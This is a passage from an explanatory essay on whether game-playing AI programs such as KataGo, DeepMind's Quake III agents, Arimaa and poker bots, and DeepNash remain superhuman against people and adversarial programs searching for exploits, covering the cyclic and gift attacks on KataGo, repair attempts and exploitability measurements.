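Two other explanations seem more likely. One is that few people were looking for weaknesses. Most players used KataGo to improve their own Go, and nobody seems to have run a public contest with prizes for beating it, like the one for OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot.

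The attack was also hard to discover by chance. A player had to give up most of the board and start a group that looked dead, then spend perhaps a hundred moves surrounding a ring that KataGo could have saved at any time. Until the capture, the player would seem to be losing badly, and anyone who gave up halfway would not have learned whether the plan worked. Wu estimated that large rings arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand games, and a player who came across one would still have to work out how to create the next.

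The adversary could keep losing for as long as necessary. A person playing five games a day would need more than 500 years to play as many games as the adversary did. People learn much more from each game, so the comparison exaggerates the adversary's advantage, but it gives some idea of why a machine succeeded where casual human play had not.

### Was this really a human victory?

Several readers objected when the blog post appeared under the title "Go has been un-solved". One commenter argued that a KataGo-style program had found the strategy using a great deal of computing power, and that humans had merely carried it out. The commenter imagined a player with unlimited access to a simulated copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If a computer queried the copy millions of times to find a flaw, it would be unclear whether the player or the computer deserved credit for the win.

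The post's author replied that strong chess players routinely prepare with computers. A player who wins by using a computer's refutation of an opponent's favourite opening still wins the game, just as if the idea had come from a friend or a book. Pelrine also couldn't memorise a winning sequence, because every game went differently. He had to understand the attack well enough to apply it to new positions.

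The objection is right that these games are not evidence that people would have found the cyclic attack on their own, and the three years before it suggest that they might have taken a long time. A measure of how much unaided practice it takes to beat KataGo should not count Pelrine's study of the adversary's games.

Pelrine's preparation with a computer doesn't support the claim that KataGo is superhuman against people who are trying to exploit it. Preparing this way is legal, and Pelrine made every move himself. Top players at tournaments also face opponents who have studied them with every tool available. The post expresses doubt that a generally weak player could ever beat Carlsen through a flaw like KataGo's, however thorough the preparation. A human champion who lost a large ring of stones this way would probably watch for the same attack in the next game, while the bot on KGS lost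 14 times.

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, published in 2024 after several attempts to defend Go programs against the attack, FAR AI's chief executive Adam Gleave said the team had started using the phrase "typically superhuman" instead of "superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". An opponent who has learned the attack can deliberately bring about the worst case against a bot with this flaw.

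## Attempts to repair the Go programs

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began repairing the program in December 2022, the month he learned of the cyclic attack. Go researchers tested each repaired version by training new adversaries against it and counting how often the adversaries won. OpenAI, by contrast, had patched its 2017 Dota bot without reporting another public test.

### Starting games from dangerous positions

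Because rings of stones hardly ever arose in self-play, Wu started some training games with a ring already on the board. KataGo finished these games against itself, and its network learned from the results. At first, 0.08% of games began this way, using positions based on the original adversary's play. Online Go players then found other kinds of ring that the program mishandled. Wu added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

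The repair worked against the attack it was designed for. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that by May 2023 KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. Before the repair, it had lost every game against that adversary when playing without search.

The researchers then resumed training the adversary, this time against the repaired network. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary still captured a ring, but now built it along the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

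In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with two later networks. Each row below shows a cyclic adversary trained to beat the network in that row.

| KataGo network | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
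| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Some training runs found better attacks than others, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that the repair was making KataGo worse. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against the December 2023 network itself. Tseng and colleagues guess that the earlier adversary had settled on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

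In February 2024 Wu added positions from the attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary trained against that network was winning only 3% of its games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. But training a successor to that adversary took only 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), less than 1% of the roughly 41,500 used to train KataGo. That figure understates the computation behind the attack, because the successor started from an earlier adversary. The successor's whole training history used about 9% as much computation as KataGo's.

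### The gift attack

One of the attacks on the December 2023 network relied on superko, a rule that prevents endless loops of captures by forbidding players from recreating an earlier board position. This attack did not involve rings.

The adversary leaves some apparently dead stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo then plays a pointless move, called a gift, that lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back, but here that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the extra move to make a second eye, so the apparently dead group lives. In a game described in FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. Its first gift, at move 206, was harmless. Gifts at moves 344 and 366 revived two of the adversary's groups, and KataGo lost the game as a result.

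This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold for this network at 64 visits, so KataGo was losing at a setting where it should beat any professional in ordinary play. The attack was much less effective at higher visit counts.

Wu offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR AI's summary of the experiments. Similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where the gift is usually harmless because the moves come in a different order. When he changed the superko rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same, so the network had apparently not learned that the rule could matter there. The mistake becomes visible only two or three moves later, so a little more search usually catches it.

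Wu's February update included positions from the gift attack, and the adversary then lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. But training on ring positions alone, however many, would not have prepared KataGo for the gift attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also built a repaired program. They started with the June 2022 network and trained it against the original adversary until its win rate levelled off. They then trained the adversary against the improved program, and repeated the cycle for nine rounds. The program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, a far larger share than Wu had given to ring positions. It played the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

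Given at least a little search, each new version of the program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so the two sides did not cycle as the rock-paper-scissors programs did. Each version's training data included games from every previous round, which probably helped it keep its defenses against the old attacks. But the ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final program at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536.

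The program had never trained against the ninth adversary, but it had trained against that adversary's eight predecessors. For a more independent test, the team trained two adversaries that had taken no part in the nine rounds:

- One left many of its own stones open to immediate capture while the program built a long, loosely connected ring. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.
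- The other spent its first few moves passing. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

Both attacks still won by capturing rings. The first used about 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program and its attackers. The nine rounds had therefore made the program harder to beat when it searched heavily, but a new attack that took fairly little computing power still worked at 512 visits.

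The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended program. The loss of strength is modest, but it helps explain why a developer who mainly wants a strong Go program might prefer Wu's lighter repair.

The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly whenever the program used 16 or more visits. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer than most, beat every earlier version of the program, including those that had seemed secure. Testers who had stopped after round eight might reasonably have concluded that the program was safe. The original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high search. A failed search for exploits is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the testers can show that they searched long enough.

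Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defences took 282. Tseng and colleagues find this encouraging because it means fixing a known attack takes little compute. They suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might let developers train against enough of them to cover the whole family. But a developer who wants to fix attacks before anyone uses them also needs the compute to find them.

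### A different kind of network

Wu had suspected that KataGo misjudged rings partly because of its convolutional network. A transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the problem.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch through self-play alone. They estimated that it reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits. FAR AI arranged three games against professionals, and the program won two. It lost the first of its two games against Ryan Li after mishandling a complicated opening pattern, and won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid that pattern.

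The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary had never trained against it but still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536. So convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that always plays an equally strong opponent may explore few unusual positions.

These results don't show how easy it would be to attack a fully trained transformer. The team's program had only 563 GPU-days of training, and its adversary had more than four times as much, most of it carried over from the attack on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

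A mixture of the two designs did better in an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju and colleagues compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Both networks learned from a million human games, then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

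The choice of network therefore seems to matter somewhat, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against their new network. KataGo's May 2023 network also did well against the original adversary, and then lost nearly half its games to a retrained one.

### Can people still beat a repaired program?

Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that an ordinary human player would avoid. None of the repaired programs meets this standard. An amateur who took over from the program at the right moment could nearly always save the ring by capturing the small group inside it.

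But this definition concerns the program's mistakes, and a person may not be able to bring those mistakes about. Kellin Pelrine, who had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot before the repair, studied the new adversaries' games and tried to copy them. FAR AI's project pages describe his results:

| Attack | Program | Visits | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1 | Won, after some failed attempts |
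| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 256 and 512 | Lost several attempts |
| Cyclic, designed for the December 2023 network | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Won, after more than 20 failed attempts |
| Cyclic, designed for the May 2024 network | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Won, after two failed attempts |
| Cyclic | Transformer | 65,536 | Won |

Pelrine found the gift attack the hardest to use against a program that searched. He could set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the gift. *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the player must balance the value of moves across the rest of the board, so that the program neither plays elsewhere nor examines the trap too closely. According to the page, this "requires increasing precision at higher visits" and is difficult for people to learn.

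The attack that took more than 20 attempts was difficult for a similar reason. Pelrine could build and surround the ring, but KataGo kept defending it in time. He finally won by making his last threat look like an ordinary attempt to capture some valuable stones attached to the ring. KataGo played elsewhere, and he captured them. KataGo could still have saved the ring then, but it played elsewhere again.

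The attack designed for the May 2024 network uses a larger ring and was much easier. Pelrine needed only three attempts to beat the December 2023 network with it at 4,096 visits, far above the superhuman threshold, and FAR AI thought people could probably make it work at even higher visit counts. Pelrine chose the older network to compare the attacks' difficulty, so the game doesn't show whether a person could beat the May 2024 network.

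The repair therefore gave KataGo more protection from people than from machines. The December 2023 network lost 65% of its games at 4,096 visits to the cyclic adversary trained against it, while Pelrine, an expert, needed more than 20 attempts to win once with the same attack at 512 visits. But the protection varied by attack, and a later adversary used a method that was easier for a person to copy. Pelrine won only once with each attack, which is too little to estimate how often he would win with practice. He also worked from records of successful attacks, so his results are weak evidence of how long people would take to find a new one unaided.

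### Where the weakness stands in 2026

In March 2026 Wu said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying research problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network handle such positions reliably.

In his view, the difficulty is the number of possible cases. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the groups outside may have more or fewer liberties than the ring. These features combine into far more situations than anyone could add by hand. People often grasp the idea after a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of many combinations. Wu argued in his earlier comment on *Beyond the Board* that an adversary probably finds one or two of the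 remaining flaws more or less by chance, then concentrates on those without discovering the others.

KataGo's developers have since changed its architecture. They added experimental support for training transformers in May 2026, according to the release notes, and officially released the first transformer networks in July. The main run began switching its self-play to transformers in August, according to the training log. In the September update, the developers describe training as fast and healthy but do not mention rings.

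The new networks are stronger than KataGo's earlier ones and have had far more development than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat, so their win over the transformer is only a rough guide to how the new networks would do. Training another adversary against the new networks would be the obvious test, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The latest measured result is the 56% win rate against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, because they would have had to adapt their software.

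A new attack would probably succeed at some level of search, since every repaired program that Tseng and colleagues attacked eventually lost to a new adversary. It is much less clear whether a person could use the strategy it found. All these programs were frozen while the adversaries trained against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying a program that keeps updating as its opponents look for exploits, so that attackers no longer have a fixed target.

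## Quake III and Arimaa: tests that gave humans practice first

DeepMind asked two people to look for weaknesses in its agents for Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooting game, and let them practise for hours, whereas most people who played KataGo were not looking for weaknesses. In the Arimaa Challenge, a yearly board-game contest that began in 2004, human defenders got practice more slowly. They could study a program's games between rounds of a match, while its developer was not allowed to change it.

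### Thirty agents and forty people

In capture the flag, one of Quake III's team modes, players take the flag from the other team's base and carry it back to their own. A capture counts only if their own flag is at their base. Players can tag opponents with a laser-like gadget. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

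In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents side by side. Each agent saw only the pixels on its own screen and played with and against others of similar skill. If an agent was doing badly against another, it copied that agent and continued with small random changes to its training settings. The software generated a new map for every game so the agents couldn't memorise a layout.

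The main test was a tournament with 40 people with experience of first-person games. After two warm-up games against scripted bots, each person played seven games in randomly assigned teams, without talking to the other players or knowing which were agents. Pairs of humans captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than pairs of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning.

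This is good evidence about ordinary play against experienced gamers, but weaker evidence about play against the best Quake players, because the "strong" humans in the published comparison were the top eight of the 40.

### What the two testers learned

DeepMind ran a separate study to test whether human ingenuity and teamwork could uncover exploits. Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other throughout, played as a team against a fixed pair of agents.

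In one part of the study, every game used the same particularly complex map, which the agents had never seen in training. The testers played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and then coordinated their flag runs to avoid those routes. After six hours they were winning consistently. They had played at most 72 games by then, since each game lasts five minutes.

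DeepMind then switched to a new map for each game. The testers couldn't find a reliable strategy, winning only 25% of games and drawing 6.3%.

The 25% figure became much better known than the earlier success. The preprint's main text reports it, "even after twelve hours of practice", but leaves the fixed-map wins to the supplement. The version published in *Science* in 2019 repeated the figure in a sentence that the Taipei Times (2019) quoted. According to IEEE Spectrum, the *Science* paper also left the fixed-map result to a supplementary document. Anyone who read only the main text would think that two professionals had failed to exploit the agents after twelve hours, when they had managed it on one map in six.

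It is also unclear whether the twelve hours include those six. If they do, the testers had only six hours to find something that worked on changing maps.

The testers' 25% win rate is less precise than it looks, because the published account gives percentages but no game counts. The smallest number of games that fits both the win and draw percentages is 16, with four wins and one draw. If they played 16 games, their long-run win rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 52%.

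Changing the maps made knowledge of the agents' routes useless, but it also replaced an unusually complex map with more typical ones, where the agents may have been stronger anyway. The testers' method suggests that they won mainly because they knew the routes. A few more hours of play on a single ordinary map would have shown whether that was the main reason.

### How much did practice help?

Even the 25% looks high compared with the tournament, where no all-human team beat a pair of agents. Practice probably helped, but the testers could also talk to each other and may have been better players to begin with. Amir Sadik and Sarah York took part in the study, according to the preprint's acknowledgements. Sadik also co-wrote the paper on DeepMind Lab, the software that ran the game, so at least one tester may have known the software unusually well.

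A later experiment gives a slightly better comparison. The original agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and responded to a newly visible opponent in less than half the time humans took. *Capture the Flag*, a blog post by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), describes new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay comparable to human reaction times. The exploitability testers won 30% of games against these agents, a modest lead over the other strong players, who won 21%. Intermediate players won 12%.

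The random-map result therefore supports only the claim that one skilled pair found no reliable exploit in twelve hours or less. A single pair is a very small sample. If OpenAI had tested OpenAI Five against one randomly chosen team instead of thousands, it would almost certainly have missed the split-pushing exploit.

The fixed-map result arguably matters more for competitive Quake, because tournament players know their maps in advance. According to the 2019 post, DeepMind had extended its methods to the full game, including maps that professionals use, and the agents were starting to challenge its own researchers. Studying the agents' routes should work best on known maps, but the post gives no results from a similar exploitation test in the full game.

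### A game designed to be hard for computers

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa in 2002. Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov had prompted him to look for a game that people could play with an ordinary chess set but that would be harder than chess for computers. Syed and Syed (2003) presented Arimaa as a game with simple rules that would resist brute-force search, in which a program examines huge numbers of possible continuations.

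In Arimaa, each player has 16 pieces, ranked from the elephant down to the rabbits. Strong pieces can push, pull or immobilise weaker ones, and a player normally wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. Wu (2015), in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program*, explains why the game was hard for computers. A turn consists of up to four single-square steps, so a player has about 17,000 legal moves on average. But the board changes slowly, so people can plan ahead without considering most of those moves. Captures are also harder to bring about than in chess, and many positions depend on long-term judgement.

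The Syeds offered at least $10,000 to the first developer whose program won the Challenge before 2020. They wanted a program to win through better software rather than faster hardware, so programs had to run on ordinary computers. The official Arimaa rules for 2004 specified a machine costing no more than about $1,000.

Those rules also controlled who could adapt, and when:

- To qualify, a program had to play at least 20 rated games online, including six against at least three different people. Games against its developers didn't count.
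- Once developers had submitted a program for the playoffs, they could not change it by hand until the match was over. The program could modify itself, as long as the process was automatic.
- The human played eight games over two weeks, never more than one a day, and could study past games in between. Computer help in choosing moves was forbidden.
- After the match, the organisers put the playoff programs online for anyone to play, partly so that people could prepare for the following year.

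The 2005 Arimaa rules kept the ban on manual changes. This ban prevented the kind of overnight repairs that OpenAI made to its one-on-one Dota bot between opponents in 2017. But the defender in 2004 may not have been able to practise against the exact program he would face, because the public could play the submitted version only after the match.

Later contests added a screening stage. The top two programs in the Arimaa computer championship competed for the right to play the Challenge in matches that Wu describes as games against human players. The challenger then had to defeat three selected defenders, playing at least three games against each.

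### Eleven human victories

The official Arimaa site lists the result for every year. The scores below give the program's wins first.

| Year | Score |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 0–8 |
| 2005 | 1–7 |
| 2006 | 1–8 |
| 2007 | 1–8 |
| 2008 | 0–9 |
| 2009 | 2–7 |
| 2010 | 3–6 |
| 2011 | 1–8 |
| 2012 | 3–6 |
| 2013 | 1–8 |
| 2014 | 2–7 |
| 2015 | 7–2 |

Syed was the defender in 2004, and he beat David Fotland's program Bomb in all eight games. Fotland stopped working on Arimaa after 2005, but Bomb kept winning the computer championship until 2008. If it was also the challenger in those years, the defenders from 2006 to 2008 faced a program that had barely changed and that people had been able to play for years. They won 25 of 27 games. That result is consistent with people learning to beat a program that barely changed, but it isn't strong evidence of learning, because Syed had already won every game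 in 2004.

Arimaa programs improved, winning 3 of 43 games from 2004 to 2008 and 12 of 54 from 2009 to 2014. Because the contest took place every year under published rules, the record includes the programs' failures as well as their eventual success. OpenAI and DeepMind, by contrast, initially kept some of their matches against professionals private.

### Sharp's win in 2015

David Wu, who later created KataGo, won the Arimaa Challenge with a program called Sharp. It won 28 of its 30 screening games against people, then beat the three defenders 7–2 overall. Harvard's engineering school reported that Sharp won all three best-of-three matches and earned Wu a $12,000 prize.

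Sharp used the same basic kind of search as strong chess programs, even though Syed had designed Arimaa to resist that kind of search. Wu had made the search much more selective and improved how the program evaluated positions. By Wu's measurements, Sharp gained about 400 Elo points in the year before the match, enough to beat its earlier version roughly ten times for every loss.

The result shows that programs had become much stronger. A program with a two-in-nine chance of winning each game, the 2014 challenger's success rate, would win all three matches about once in 500 attempts. But an evenly matched program would win all three one time in eight, so the result doesn't show that Sharp was better than the defenders. Wu thought Sharp had probably needed some luck, and described it as at least close to the level of top players, if not already stronger.

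Arimaa was also only 13 years old, and few people had spent long mastering it. Wu told Harvard SEAS that players were still learning and refining their strategy. Beating the best players of such a young game is less demanding than beating the best Go players, who can draw on centuries of knowledge.

The defenders had only about a month to prepare for this version of Sharp and play the match. The computer championship was due to finish by 15 March, and Sharp won the Challenge on 18 April. They could probably learn something from its screening games, but experience against the much weaker 2014 version may have been a poor guide.

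In earlier years, people could spend the months after a match playing the programs and come back for the next one. Sharp passed a demanding exhibition match, but its win closed the Challenge, so there was no official rematch after a year of study. A rematch would have tested whether people could adapt to Sharp, just when that test would have been most informative.

### Practice, versions and incentives

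| Test | Who practised | Time to adapt | Program | Incentive for the humans | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quake III, one map | Two professional testers | Six hours | A fixed pair of agents | An assignment to find exploits | Won consistently |
| Quake III, changing maps | The same two testers | Up to twelve hours | Fixed agents | The same assignment | Won 25%, drew 6.3% |
| Arimaa, 2004 | Omar Syed | Two-week match, plus earlier public games | Bomb, with no manual changes | Defending a prize he had offered | Won 8–0 |
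| Arimaa, 2015 | Three selected defenders | About a month | Sharp, greatly improved since 2014 | Defending an unbroken human record | Lost 2–7 |

The Quake testers had much less time than the Arimaa defenders, but they spent it looking for flaws. The defenders' job was to win, and for eleven years good ordinary play may have been enough. They had little reason to spend months searching for strange tactics that worked only against computers, and the contest was over by the time they might have needed them.

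The Arimaa prize also went to developers. A player who found an exploit in Sharp after April 2015 could not have won anything from the Challenge, whereas visitors in Seattle won prizes for beating OpenAI's bot.

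## Poker and Stratego: long matches against players who studied the program

Poker professionals have had tens of thousands of hands in which to look for a program's weaknesses, whereas the Arimaa defenders met each program only a few times. The poker matches are long because luck matters so much in the game that a short match is a very poor measure of skill.

### Luck and milli-big-blinds

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and combines them with up to five shared ones. A hand has up to four rounds of betting, and a player who folds gives up the chips they have bet so far. In the two-player or "heads-up" game, one player starts each hand by putting in a fixed amount, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. They swap roles every hand. Limit games fix the size of each bet, while no-limit games let players bet any amount up to all their chips.

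Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (milli-big-blinds, or mbb) per hand. Someone who always folds loses a big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the rest, an average of 750 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues mention 50 mbb per hand as a common benchmark for what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player.

Luck gives the result of a single hand of limit hold'em a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, a hundred times the size of a 50 mbb edge. After 100 hands, a player with an edge of 50 mbb per hand would be behind about 46% of the time. Detecting that edge takes about 27,000 hands under the one-in-twenty rule used earlier for rock-paper-scissors. No-limit results vary even more, because players can bet all their chips on one hand.

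Organisers can remove some of the luck by dealing every hand twice with the cards swapped, so that each side plays both sets of cards. Even so, both no-limit matches below needed weeks of play.

### Claudico's defeat in 2015

The first no-limit match between professionals and a program took place at a Pittsburgh casino from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Ganzfried, who helped build the program, Claudico, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). Four leading heads-up specialists played 20,000 hands each and together finished 732,713 chips ahead. With a big blind of 100 chips, they won 92 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Even after 80,000 hands, this result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level.

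Claudico's main weakness came from the way its developers had simplified the game. No-limit hold'em is far too large to solve, so they had a supercomputer work out a strategy for a smaller version with only a few bet sizes. When a human bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the two nearest sizes, chosen at random. If x is the actual bet and A and B are the sizes below and above it, all as fractions of the pot, then

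chance of treating x as A = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

For example, a bet of 100 into a pot of 500 is 0.2 of the pot. If the nearest sizes are 0 and 0.25, Claudico would treat the bet as no bet one time in six.

After a mistake like this, the program kept using the wrong pot size for the rest of the hand. In one hand it folded after putting in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because the strategy it looked up was for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000. It needed only about a 25% chance of winning to justify staying in, and it had about 33% against its opponent's actual cards. Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, seemed to consider this the program's biggest weakness. Ganzfried agreed that such errors could become costly against opponents who tried to cause them.

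During the match, the developers also stopped Claudico from making very large bets in the final betting round, because it was choosing poor hands to bluff with. Another professional, Dong Kim, later told Ganzfried that the players had analysed these bets and found that Claudico was making money from them.

### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Two of Claudico's developers returned in January 2017 with a new program, Libratus. Over 20 days, it played 120,000 hands against four professionals, including Kim and Jason Les from the first match. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus won by 147 mbb a hand and beat each of the four professionals. If the hands were independent, luck alone would produce a margin this large in only about one in 5,000 matches.

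The professionals' basic strategy was to find weaknesses in the program, according to Communications of the ACM. The prize money gave them mixed incentives to work together. Each received at least $20,000 from a pool of $200,000, and the remaining $120,000 depended on how far each finished ahead of the worst performer. (Claudico's opponents had shared $100,000 in a similar way.) A player who found an exploit could earn more by using it, but might reduce their own share by telling the others. The total payout was the same whether or not the humans beat the program.

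Libratus handled unusual bets much better than Claudico. In the later rounds of a hand, it calculated a new strategy for the exact amount its opponent bet. Brown and Sandholm tested this method in a small version of poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Rounding bets to the nearest known size left a program exploitable for 1,465 mbb a hand, and the new method reduced this to 119.

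In the first two rounds Libratus still mostly rounded bets, so it repaired those gaps overnight:

1. At the end of each day, it looked at the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals had used most.
2. It picked three that were both common and far from any size in its stored strategy.
3. It spent the night calculating how to respond to them.
4. In the morning, it added the responses that were accurate enough.

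The professionals were therefore showing the program where to improve. Libratus calculated sound responses that would work against anyone. It mostly did not target the professionals' mistakes, since doing so could have made it easier to exploit. It also changed its bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, so that the professionals had to keep adjusting.

### Playing a program that keeps changing

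OpenAI had also repaired its one-on-one Dota 2 bot overnight, but by hand and usually before a new opponent arrived. The four poker professionals faced a program that changed throughout their match. They had about 6,000 hands a day between them to test an idea before the next repair. The significance figure for the whole match implies that luck moved an average day's result by about 180 mbb a hand, more than Libratus's winning margin, so the professionals could rarely have told from the score alone whether a new trick was working.

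But the repairs covered only first-round bet sizes. If Libratus had had a serious flaw elsewhere, such as in how it bluffed late in a hand, the professionals would have had all 20 days to find it. They found none, which is good evidence that the program had no weakness that four experts could easily find and use.

The win supports the claim that the whole system, including its nightly repairs, was superhuman even against people trying to exploit it. It is less clear how a frozen copy would have done. Another long match between the professionals and the final version, with the repairs switched off, would have helped to separate the strength of the strategy from the benefit of changing it each night.

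Pluribus, a 2019 poker program for tables with more than two players, also played professionals repeatedly. Its results depend more on who is at the table. With several opponents, even an equilibrium strategy can lose on average, because one opponent's mistakes can benefit another.

### Calculating the worst case

In small enough games, researchers can calculate a program's exploitability instead of waiting for people to find its flaws. Bowling and colleagues did this in 2015 for heads-up limit hold'em, which has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. Their program, Cepheus, learned by self-play. At every decision, it tracked how much better each alternative would have done, then chose the more promising ones more often. Training took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

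The best possible opponent would gain only 0.986 mbb a hand against the finished strategy. To decide whether this was close enough to perfect, the researchers imagined someone who played that best response without a single mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. For that many hands, the one-in-twenty rule sets the threshold at

1.64 × 5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb

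Cepheus's exploitability is just below this level, so a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish its strategy from a perfect one. Even the ideal opponent would have about a 6% chance of being behind after 70 years of play.

Visitors to the project's website could play Cepheus and look up its strategy. Over two years they played about 3.6 million hands. Among the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, even the best fifth lost 87 mbb a hand. The researchers ranked players on one half of their hands and measured them on the other half, so that lucky players wouldn't look skilled. Most visitors didn't complete a 100-hand match, so these results would be weak evidence by themselves, but the calculation had already ruled out any exploit worth more than 1 mbb.

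Bowling and colleagues also measured how older programs did against Cepheus and against a best response. The figures are losses in mbb per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 8 | 106 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 9 | 37 |
| Cepheus, 2014 | 0 | 1 |

Polaris narrowly beat a group of professionals in 2008, although the right opponent could have won 235 mbb per hand from it. A match against a nearly perfect player would not have revealed this weakness, just as it would not have revealed the rock-heavy program's.

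### No-limit programs that would have done better to fold

No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, so nobody can calculate exploitability exactly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, found a way to calculate a minimum instead. They wrote a simple opponent that could query a bot for how it would act with each of the 1,326 possible private hands. The opponent used this information and the bot's actual bets to calculate how likely the bot was to hold each hand. It then chose the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming nobody would bet again. This strategy is crude but follows the rules of poker, so the best response must win at least as much.

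They tested four strong bots from the main annual competition for poker programs, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. The table shows each bot's losses, in mbb per hand, to an opponent that never bet and to the most successful version of the opponent they tried.

| Bot | Loss to an opponent that only called or folded | Largest loss measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
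| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Folding every hand loses 750 mbb, far less than any of the four bots lost. In the 2016 competition, less than 24 mbb had separated the top three programs in their matches against one another. Slumbot had also beaten Act1 in that competition, although Act1 was less exploitable in this test.

Much of the problem came from treating similar hands as identical. Removing this shortcut didn't solve it, because doing so took so much memory that only a few bet sizes could be included. One such bot lost 2,403 mbb a hand when its opponent used other sizes.

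A human could not easily win this much, because people can't check what a bot would do with every hand, and they see its cards only when nobody folds. Claudico wasn't in the test, but it used the same general design, and four excellent players won only 92 mbb a hand from it. If its flaws were anywhere near as large, the players uncovered only a small part of them in 80,000 hands.

A program can also pass this test and still be exploitable. Against the bot that did not group hands, the crude opponent lost 536 mbb a hand when it used only the bot's own bet sizes, although a true best response limited to those sizes would have won 90. Libratus, which appeared a month later, used methods designed to reduce both kinds of error, but Brown and Sandholm give exact exploitability figures only for smaller games.

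### Stratego before 2025

In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each, then take turns moving one piece at a time. A piece's rank stays hidden until it battles an enemy piece, and a player wins by capturing the enemy's flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, and the methods behind the best poker programs become impractical with so much hidden information.

DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 online games against people in April 2022, and The Decoder reported that it "reliably beats human professionals". Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this test was much weaker than it looked. Most good players had already left the website, and those who remained did not know that they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed. Much like AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder, they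 had no reason to look for exploits. Sokota and colleagues had built a rival program, but later results support their criticism. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games to most of the top-ranked players it met.

### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

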